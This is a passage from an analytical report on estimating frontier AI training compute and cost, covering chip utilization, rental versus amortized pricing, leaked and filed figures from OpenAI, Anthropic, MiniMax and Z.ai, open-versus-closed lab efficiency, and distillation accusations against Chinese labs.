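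Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, has the opposite weakness. Its links run at the full 900 gigabytes per second, but its 16-bit peak is only 148 TFLOP/s, 15% of the H800's. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek includes many H20s, so treating all 50,000 as H100s would greatly overstate what DeepSeek could train.

Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on fast links, because at each mixture-of-experts layer the cluster sends every token to its chosen experts and collects the results. In *MegaScale-MoE*, ByteDance's Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that communication took 32% of training time for one of the company's models before they optimized it.

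Their best-known result is that utilization fell from 32.5% to 27.9% when they trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 H800s instead of 240. This was mainly because they kept the amount of text per training step fixed, not because the chips communicated more. Each chip had less to do, and chips holding different layers of the model spent more of each step waiting for one another. When they increased the text in proportion to the number of chips, throughput rose almost proportionally too. The drop is therefore weak evidence that large closed labs lose utilization as their clusters grow.

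Software made a bigger difference. On the same 1,440 chips, the widely used Megatron-LM program trained the same model at about half the speed, which implies roughly 15% utilization. A closed lab with good engineers might need half the GPU-hours an outsider would need to run the same recipe on the same chips.

Newer hardware can reduce the share of training time spent on communication. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 chips with NVLink, while an ordinary H100 server connects eight. For a model like V3, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts communication between experts at about 20% of training time when that communication stays inside one NVL72 rack, compared with 40–60% when it crosses H100 servers. Both figures are from before optimization.

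Faster chips don't necessarily reach the same utilization. Jin and colleagues found that utilization fell as arithmetic speed rose, because mixture-of-experts models also spend time moving data through memory, which has sped up less than arithmetic. Problems during a run can lower the figure too. During Beam's training, Reflection's chips reached 21% of their 16-bit peak when running steadily, but averaged 18% once Reflection counted the slow warm-ups after 103 restarts. Only 77% of the total time went into steps that Reflection kept, so the overall figure was about 18% × 77% = 14%. That 77% rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run, after Reflection had fixed its software.

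### Chips that closed labs use

The table converts utilization into useful speed, meaning the average number of training operations per chip per second. All the percentages are relative to the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Run | Chip | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilization | Useful speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | TPU v4 | 275 | 46% | 127 |
| *Mecellem Models*, 4 billion parameters | H100 | 989 | 19% | 185 |
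| ByteDance, 352 billion parameters | H800 | 989 | 28–32% | 276–321 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 989 | 35% | 342 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 989 | 35% | 342 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 989 | 56% | 558 |
| Beam, overall | GB300 | 2,250 | 14% | 312 |
| Beam, running steadily | GB300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

Reported efficiency varies about threefold on the H100 alone. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on small Turkish-language models, reports about 19–21%, while *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a safety study that trained on 128 H100s, reports 56%. The same number of GPU-hours on the same chip may therefore represent very different amounts of training at two labs.

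Efficiency is harder to estimate for Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google publishes so little about its recent runs. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modeling AI hardware, tests its predictions against the 2022 model PaLM. PaLM's 6,144 chips reached 57.8% efficiency counting every operation they performed, but 46.2% counting only those the model needed. The difference was repeated work, which chips often do because storing intermediate results would take too much memory. Using the 57.8% figure would overestimate the training compute by a quarter. PaLM's chips, TPU v4, are also several generations old, so even 46.2% may not be a good estimate for Gemini.

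OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the company had computing capacity equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses a mixture of Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for about half of Anthropic's power capacity. One Trainium2 has an 8-bit peak of 1,299 TFLOP/s, or 0.66 times that of an H100. That ratio compares peaks and doesn't measure how well Anthropic's software uses the chips. If Anthropic reached 25% of peak on Trainium2 while OpenAI reached 35% on H100s, a Trainium2 would do the work of 0.47 H100s.

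Chinese labs' training efficiency on Huawei's chips is also hard to estimate. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* measures how fast the chips serve DeepSeek's models, which is a poor guide to training. Training also needs a backward pass, and the chips have to synchronize parameter updates at every step, so a slow network or one faulty chip can hold up the whole cluster. An analyst who knows only how many Huawei chips a lab trained on has to guess the utilization. If it could be anywhere from 14% to 35%, that alone makes the estimate of training compute uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

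### Rented chips and purchased chips

Converting chip time into dollars adds an accounting choice. A rental price already includes the servers, electricity, staff and the owner's profit. A lab that owns its chips can instead spread the purchase over the years it uses them, which accountants call amortization:

hourly cost = (purchase price + running costs over the chip's life) ÷ hours of use

Patel and colleagues' estimates for DeepSeek work out at about $32,000 per chip for servers and $19,000 to operate them. Suppose both cover four years, or about 35,000 hours. If the chips are busy 80% of the time, an hour costs about $1.80. If they are busy 40% of the time, it costs about $3.60. V3's 2.79 million GPU-hours can then have any of these costs:

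| How the cost is counted | V3's training cost |
|---|---|
| Owned chips, busy 80% of the time | $5.1 million |
| Rented at $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed | $5.6 million |
| Rented at $3 an hour | $8.4 million |
| Owned chips, busy 40% of the time | $10.1 million |
| The full price of 2,048 chips at $30,000 each | $61 million |

The bottom row is what a newcomer would pay to buy the chips, though the run used them for only two months. The rows for owned chips probably understate the cost of an H800, because the average includes many H20s.

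Rental prices also change with the market and the contract. Epoch AI puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. For Anthropic, it assumes $1.50 to $2.50 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024, because the company probably got long-term discounts and some of its chips were cheaper.

The choice of chip can distort a comparison between two closed labs' budgets. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI. But an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's year-end power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or that its capacity may have grown mostly late in the year. Inferring Anthropic's compute from its spending at OpenAI's prices could therefore give a figure well below the real one.

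Keeping spare chips adds a smaller cost. In each 72-chip rack, Reflection trained on 64 chips and kept the other eight for lower-priority jobs and to replace faulty ones. A lab that rents whole racks and leaves its spares idle pays 12.5% more for each hour of training than if it paid only for the chips it trains on.

### Converting a figure from one lab to another

Suppose an analyst wants to know what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have taken at a closed lab with GB300 chips.

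1. Start from operations, and calculate them from parameters and tokens if possible. For V3 this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If only GPU-hours are available, multiply them by the peak speed and by a utilization for the same chip, number format and stage of training.
2. If the closed lab probably has better or worse methods, adjust the number of operations, and do it only here. A comparison of GPU-hours or dollars already mixes methods with hardware, so adjusting those as well would count the hardware twice.
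3. Choose a utilization from a run on similar chips with a similar kind of model, and check that it uses the same peak. Beam's overall 14% is a reasonable low figure. Its steady 21%, multiplied by the 92% of time that Reflection used productively after its fixes, gives 19% as a higher one.
4. Divide the operations by the useful speed. At 14% to 19% of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the run would take 2.1 to 2.9 million GB300-hours.
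5. Multiply by the closed lab's own hourly cost, and state whether that is a rental price or an amortized one. At an invented $3 to $5 an hour, the run would cost between $6 million and $15 million, compared with $5.3 million for DeepSeek.

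## What do leaks, company filings and executives' statements show about the estimates?

Nobody outside the closed lab can check the dollar figure from the conversion above, but related figures occasionally become public through leaked documents, executives' remarks and the accounts that several AI companies have published since January 2026 in order to list on a stock exchange. A few of these figures describe a single training run. Most cover all of a company's spending over several months, so an analyst has to guess how much went into final training runs.

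### The GPT-4 leak

In July 2023, SemiAnalysis published an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4, which OpenAI has never confirmed. By this account, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters: 16 experts with 111 billion each, and another 55 billion that every token uses. Each token passes through two experts, so the model has 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion active parameters. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, using about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization.

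The parameter and token counts imply about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, as do the chip count and training time. This agreement is weak evidence because one source supplied both sets of numbers. The reported utilization is at least plausible, since Meta's and DeepSeek's later disclosures both imply about 35%.

SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4's training run cost about $63 million, assuming roughly $1 per A100-hour. When asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it cost more than that. Both figures could be right, because the run took about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at $1.75 an hour. Altman may also have been counting failed runs, experiments or salaries.

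There is a little outside support for the estimate of the model's size. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on stage that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang may have known the real number, or he may have been repeating the published figure.

The leak can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, because that estimate relies on the same reporting. It is a better test of methods that don't use that reporting. If the leak is right, Li's test of obscure facts underestimated GPT-4's size about threefold, which is at the limit of the method's 90% interval.

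### OpenAI's own GPU-hours

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to their model card, training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours, and the smaller one needed almost ten times fewer. This is the best public figure for the chip time of any recent OpenAI training run, because OpenAI published it and anyone can count the model's parameters.

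At $2 per GPU-hour, the larger model cost about $4.2 million to train. DeepSeek used 2.94 million H800-hours for V3 and R1 together, or 1.4 times as much chip time. So OpenAI's chip time for a small reasoning model was similar to DeepSeek's and far below the 30.84 million hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Converting the hours into operations is harder. At 35% utilization, 2.1 million H100-hours is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would need about 86 trillion pre-training tokens to use that much compute, more than two and a half times what DeepSeek used for V4. OpenAI didn't publish the token count, but 86 trillion is hard to believe. If the number was 30 trillion, pre-training took 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 12% of the chips' peak capacity over those hours. OpenAI probably used much of the time for reinforcement learning, got less than 35% utilization, or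 both. In that case, an analyst who had only the GPU-hours and assumed ordinary pre-training would have overestimated the pre-training compute by nearly a factor of three.

The smaller model has 3.6 billion active parameters, 71% as many as the larger one. If OpenAI had trained both on the same tokens, the smaller model would have taken about 71% as much chip time, but it took little more than 10%. OpenAI seems to have used about a seventh as much chip time per active parameter on the smaller model, most likely by training it on far fewer tokens.

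Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the estimates for GPT-4o use a borrowed token count, which assumes that a closed lab also trains its models of different sizes on the same number of tokens. OpenAI apparently didn't for at least one pair of its models. The evidence is limited, since reinforcement learning could account for some of the difference between the two, and small open models may not resemble what OpenAI trains for its own products. OpenAI also used its strongest internal models in training the pair, and the 2.1 million hours presumably leave out the compute for those.

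### How much of a research budget goes into final runs

The estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 starts from documents that OpenAI showed investors, which The Information and The New York Times described. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives the total of $5 billion.

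Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $480 million. It chose those dates because a lab pays for training some months before a release. The $480 million is 8% of a $6 billion total if OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years, or 12% of a $4 billion total if it wasn't spreading them at all.

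The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster, duration and rental price, that run cost about $390 million, four fifths of the total cost of all the final runs. With the other models' costs unchanged, the extremes of those ranges ($130 million and $1.2 billion) would put the final runs' share of the leaked budget between 4% and 26%. The 10% is therefore largely an estimate of one training run divided by the budget, so it can't be used to check the estimate for that run.

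MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers, offer a better test because their spending figures come from official documents and most of their models are open. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from published model details and divided it by that spending.

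| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Much of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. It is also unclear what period the spending covers, because a separate Epoch AI table based on the same prospectus gives $142 million for only the first three quarters of 2025. If that period is right, a full year at the same rate would be about $189 million, and the share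 would be nearer 17%.

The same table puts Z.ai's R&D compute for the first half of 2025 at $183 million, so roughly 85% of the year's spending came in the second half. When spending rises that fast, the result depends heavily on which models the analyst matches to which months. Denain and Wu assume a lag of one quarter. Z.ai's total also covers only computing bought from other companies, so it excludes any work on its own servers.

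All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments reach half the utilization of final runs, final runs that account for 10% of the spending account for about 18% of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. With data from only three companies, the safest conclusion is that final runs take a minority of research compute, probably between 5% and 25%. A lab's research budget therefore shouldn't be treated as the cost of its latest model.

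### OpenAI's audited accounts

The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. Audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 have since leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, who reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. Because an auditor has checked them, these totals are the most reliable figures available for OpenAI as a whole, but they combine compute with all other costs.

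| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Part of research and development paid to Microsoft | – | $10.59 billion |

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that it spent $5 billion on R&D compute, which would leave $2.8 billion of its R&D expense for salaries, stock awards and other costs. Even if the whole $7.81 billion R&D expense had gone to compute, $480 million of final training runs would be 6% of it. The audited figures therefore can't by themselves justify a final-run share much below Epoch AI's range, though the share could be lower if the cost of GPT-4.5 is overestimated.

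For 2025, the most useful number is the $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft. Zitron thinks it most likely refers to training, which is a reasonable guess because OpenAI rents most of its computing. The figure is about 18% more than the $9 billion a year that OpenAI had projected for research compute. The true total would be higher if OpenAI also rented chips for research from other cloud companies.

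OpenAI's accounts also support an outside comparison of the two largest independent labs, which put Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 at about 42% of OpenAI's. That implies about $16.2 billion for OpenAI. The accounts list payments to Microsoft of $10.59 billion for research and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, a total of $16.6 billion. The two figures differ by less than 3%, though some of the payments to Microsoft may not be for chip rental.

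A single model's cost is much harder to find in these totals. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's pre-training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, that would have cost about $55 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips poorly, so it might have brought the total to between $110 million and $220 million. That is 1–2% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for research. For final runs to reach 10%, OpenAI would have had to spend five to ten times as much on them as GPT-5 alone would have cost.

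OpenAI did train other models that year, some of which it released in 2026. The share may also have fallen as the research budget doubled, or GPT-5 may have taken more compute than Epoch AI thinks. The accounts fit each of these explanations equally well. They don't rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP either, which would have cost about $1.6 billion on the same assumptions, or 15% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research. The case against a run of that size for GPT-5 still depends on the number of chips OpenAI had at the time.

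### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus for a Nasdaq listing, and a week later it added third-quarter figures. The filing lists compute and infrastructure as a separate expense, so it is more useful than OpenAI's accounts, where compute is mixed with salaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025. Sacra, an investment-research firm, extends the figures to September in its profile *Anthropic*.

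Four rows of the following table are calculated. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is the nine-month total minus the six-month total. The expense for the last quarter of 2025 and for each of the first two quarters of 2026 can be worked out from revenue and a ratio that Anthropic calls "compute efficiency". Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts this ratio at 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026.

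| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | About $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
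| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's "compute efficiency", shown in the last column, is revenue divided by spending on compute, so it does not measure training efficiency. The ratio tripled in the first half of 2026 because customers bought far more, and it would have tripled even if Anthropic's training methods had not improved.

The 2025 rows add up to about $7.4 billion. Before the filing, the best figures came from The Information, which reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training that year and had a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI calculated from the margin and revenue of $4.5 billion that serving customers took another $2.7 billion of compute. The sum, $6.8 billion, is about 8% below the total in the filing, which is a good result for a leak combined with a calculation. The reported revenue was within 2% of the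 final $4.585 billion.

Anthropic's spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about two and a half times its quarterly average in the first half. This also supports Epoch AI's suggestion that Anthropic added most of its 2025 capacity late in the year, which would explain why it ended the year with so much capacity for what it had spent.

According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending has since grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has grown about 3× a year. These growth rates cover all compute, including what customers use, so training could have grown faster or slower.

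### Research and serving in the prospectus

The expense line doesn't separate training from serving, so Sacra cautions that dividing revenue by it doesn't give a gross margin. But the prospectus does contain a rough split for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

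A third of $8.945 billion is just under $3 billion, so research and any other uses took about $6 billion or more in six months. That is well above the $4.1 billion reported for training in the whole of 2025. The split is Anthropic's own estimate, made when it was about to sell shares and had reason to show that serving customers is profitable. It also doesn't show how Anthropic divided its research compute between final runs and experiments.

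The split affects estimates that start from prices. Revenue in the same six months was $16.286 billion, so customers paid at least 5.5 times what the compute for serving them cost, a margin of more than 80%. If the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is the margin on serving, then serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, which agrees with Downing's "less than a third".

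Nesov's guess of a 70% margin for Claude Opus 4.6, a model of the same period, may therefore be too low. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic sold at cost would overestimate active parameters threefold at a 70% margin, but more than fivefold at the margin the filing implies. That margin may not apply to Opus 4.6, because it is an average across Anthropic's many models and covers subscriptions and discounted bulk use as well as list prices. Still, the filing refutes any price-based estimate that treats Anthropic's 2026 prices as close to its costs.

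It doesn't refute Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, which allowed for a markup and concerns a different company two years earlier. Epoch AI's reading of the 2024 investor documents puts OpenAI's margin on serving at about 50%. The audited cost of revenue, $2.65 billion, would imply a margin of only 28%, but that cost probably includes more than compute.

### Dollars don't buy a fixed amount of compute

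Converting such totals into chip time can mislead because the price of compute depends on the contract, as Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

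Anthropic gave no exact premium in that statement. If short-term compute costs 50% more per chip-hour, the $9.86 billion bought only as much as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices, and an analyst who used long-term prices would overestimate the chip time by 20%. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the overestimate is 34%. Part of the jump in spending between the second and third quarters therefore came from higher prices, not more computing.

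Anthropic's annual compute expense will soon be a worse guide to how much computing it did that year. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, so until now its compute expense has been almost entirely for the use of other companies' equipment. Tully reports that Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centers that others operate. The cost of those chips will be spread over several years in its accounts.

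The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its information is incomplete and may change. But companies face legal liability for false statements in a registration statement, so its totals deserve more trust than figures from a press report or a remark on stage.

### From $4.1 billion to a training run

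The shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai can turn Anthropic's research budget into a rough figure for final runs. The press figure for 2025 gives:

10% share: $4.1 billion × 0.10 ≈ $0.4 billion

23% share: $4.1 billion × 0.23 ≈ $0.9 billion

This total covers all the final runs Anthropic paid for that year. The lower end is probably the better guess because Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a frontier lab and has fewer competitors to copy from than MiniMax. If the extra $0.6 billion in the filing was all research compute, the range becomes about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

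At $2 per H100-hour, $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion pays for about 200 to 470 million hours. At 35% utilization, those hours provide 2.6 to 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would lower this total because it uses chips less fully.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would have cost $80 million to $320 million on the same assumptions. Any cost in that range fits within the total, so the filing doesn't test the estimate. Anthropic also released several other large models within a year of Opus 4, and the accounts don't show how it divided the money among them. The filing doesn't test Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet either, because Anthropic trained that model before the period the detailed figures cover.

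Anthropic very probably didn't train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. A single run of that size would have cost about $1.6 billion, or 39% of its $4.1 billion budget. The three companies whose spending on final training runs is known each spent a much smaller share of their budgets on all those runs combined.

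## Do open and closed labs get the same capability from the same compute?

Anthropic's filing shows roughly how much compute the company could buy, but not how much capability it got from that compute. Analysts usually estimate that efficiency from open models, which works only if open and closed labs get about the same capability from the same compute.

### What an open model can prove

If an open model reaches some level of capability with training compute F, a closed lab that knew the published method and had equally good data needed at most F to reach the same level. The lab may have actually used more or less than that.

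For a lower limit, the analyst has to guess the lab's *private advantage*, A, which is how many times less compute its unpublished methods need than the best published methods of the same date. If the closed model came out t years before the open one, and published methods improve g-fold a year, then:

compute needed = F × g^t ÷ A

Treating the two kinds of lab as equally efficient means assuming that A is 1 and that the closed lab wasted nothing.

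For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives it 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has 150.0, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. Epoch AI lists GPT-5's compute as 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels "Speculative" and which is somewhat above its earlier estimate of 5 × 10²⁵. The table assumes published methods improve 4× a year.

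| OpenAI's private advantage | Compute needed in January 2026 | Compute needed in August 2025 | GPT-5's estimated compute, as a multiple of the August figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6× |
| 3× | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 18× |
| 10× | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 59× |

The better OpenAI's secret methods are, the harder it is to explain why GPT-5 took so much compute. If OpenAI has a tenfold advantage, then either it used about 60 times the compute it needed to reach K2.5's level, the estimate of GPT-5's compute is far too high, or K2.5's score and compute make Moonshot look more efficient than it is.

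### Measuring developers against each other

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure such advantages in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, and fitted this formula:

log-odds of score = b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

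The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to 100% minus the score. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect is a constant for each company. The fitted b is 0.79, so a developer effect of 0.79 raises the log-odds as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Company-specific methods mattered more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and these methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did.

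The developer effects range from 2.3× for DeepSeek to 61× for Microsoft, relative to small developers. Converting the coefficients in the paper's appendix gives about 10× for OpenAI, 9× for Anthropic, 7× for Alibaba's Qwen team and 5× for Meta. That would make OpenAI about twice as efficient as Meta and four to five times as efficient as DeepSeek.

These ratios are fragile. The range within one standard error of OpenAI's effect is 1.4× to 79×. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula only to the 61 larger models from major developers, OpenAI's advantage over Meta rose from 2× to 31×.

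Large closed models are mostly missing from the data. Most of the 809 models come from a leaderboard of open models, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same base models. For 16 models, the researchers used parameter and token counts estimated by the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warn are very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 8 to 36 times the 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP implied by Epoch AI's evidence about the cluster. In their calculation, extra compute explains more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5 looks inefficient. With a figure in the middle of the cluster range and the same b, compute explains a little over three quarters of the improvement, and most of the apparent inefficiency disappears.

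Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and got similar patterns. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they list at 10^25.8 FLOP. That matches 6 × parameters × tokens with all 671 billion of V3's parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, and counting just those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. Extra compute then explains only about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B. The mistake makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, and it would do the same to any closed lab whose mixture-of-experts models they counted this way.

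The study is good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but it doesn't establish how closed labs compare with open ones, and it leaves out reasoning models. Efficiency within one company varies 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentile of models, so a lab has no single private advantage to estimate.

### The teacher's compute

The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% in that study is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into what remained, so the figure leaves out most of the compute behind the result.

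Distillation does the same to any bound based on an open model. For example, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The scores below come from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI's review of how labs with little compute keep up. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MATH | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
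| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on R1's outputs | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on R1's outputs | 8.2 × 10²³ | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |

The R1 outputs came to about 4 billion tokens. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on them took roughly 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of that model's total training compute. An analyst who counted only the smaller model's compute would conclude that reaching 94% on MATH takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute used to train R1 raises the total to 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3.5 times as much.

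How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. There is less evidence for broad capability. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with 6 times fewer training tokens, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation contributed at most 6×. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

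If a teacher model cut K2.5's training compute threefold, the compute needed in August 2025 without a teacher would rise from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sixfold saving would raise it to 6.7 × 10²⁵, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. OpenAI's apparent sixfold waste could therefore come entirely from leaving the teacher's compute out of K2.5's total.

Closed labs also distill from their own larger models. An open model trained on a teacher's outputs is therefore a fair comparison for a small closed model such as GPT-5 mini, because neither model's compute figure includes training the teacher. The bound doesn't hold for the first model to reach a new level of capability, because no outside lab had a better model to learn from.

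### Accusations against Chinese labs

There is dispute over how much Moonshot and other Chinese developers gained from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects the larger figures Anthropic added in September.

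| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |

Exchange counts don't measure how much a model improved. At Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's February total is 34 billion tokens, more than eight times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into Qwen. Alibaba's is 1.5 trillion, about 4% of what it used to pre-train Qwen3. DeepSeek's February total is only 1.5 billion, but Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which could help more per token than copied text.

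Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but did not estimate how much. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports US controls on chip exports, and it used the accusations to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls are failing. In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

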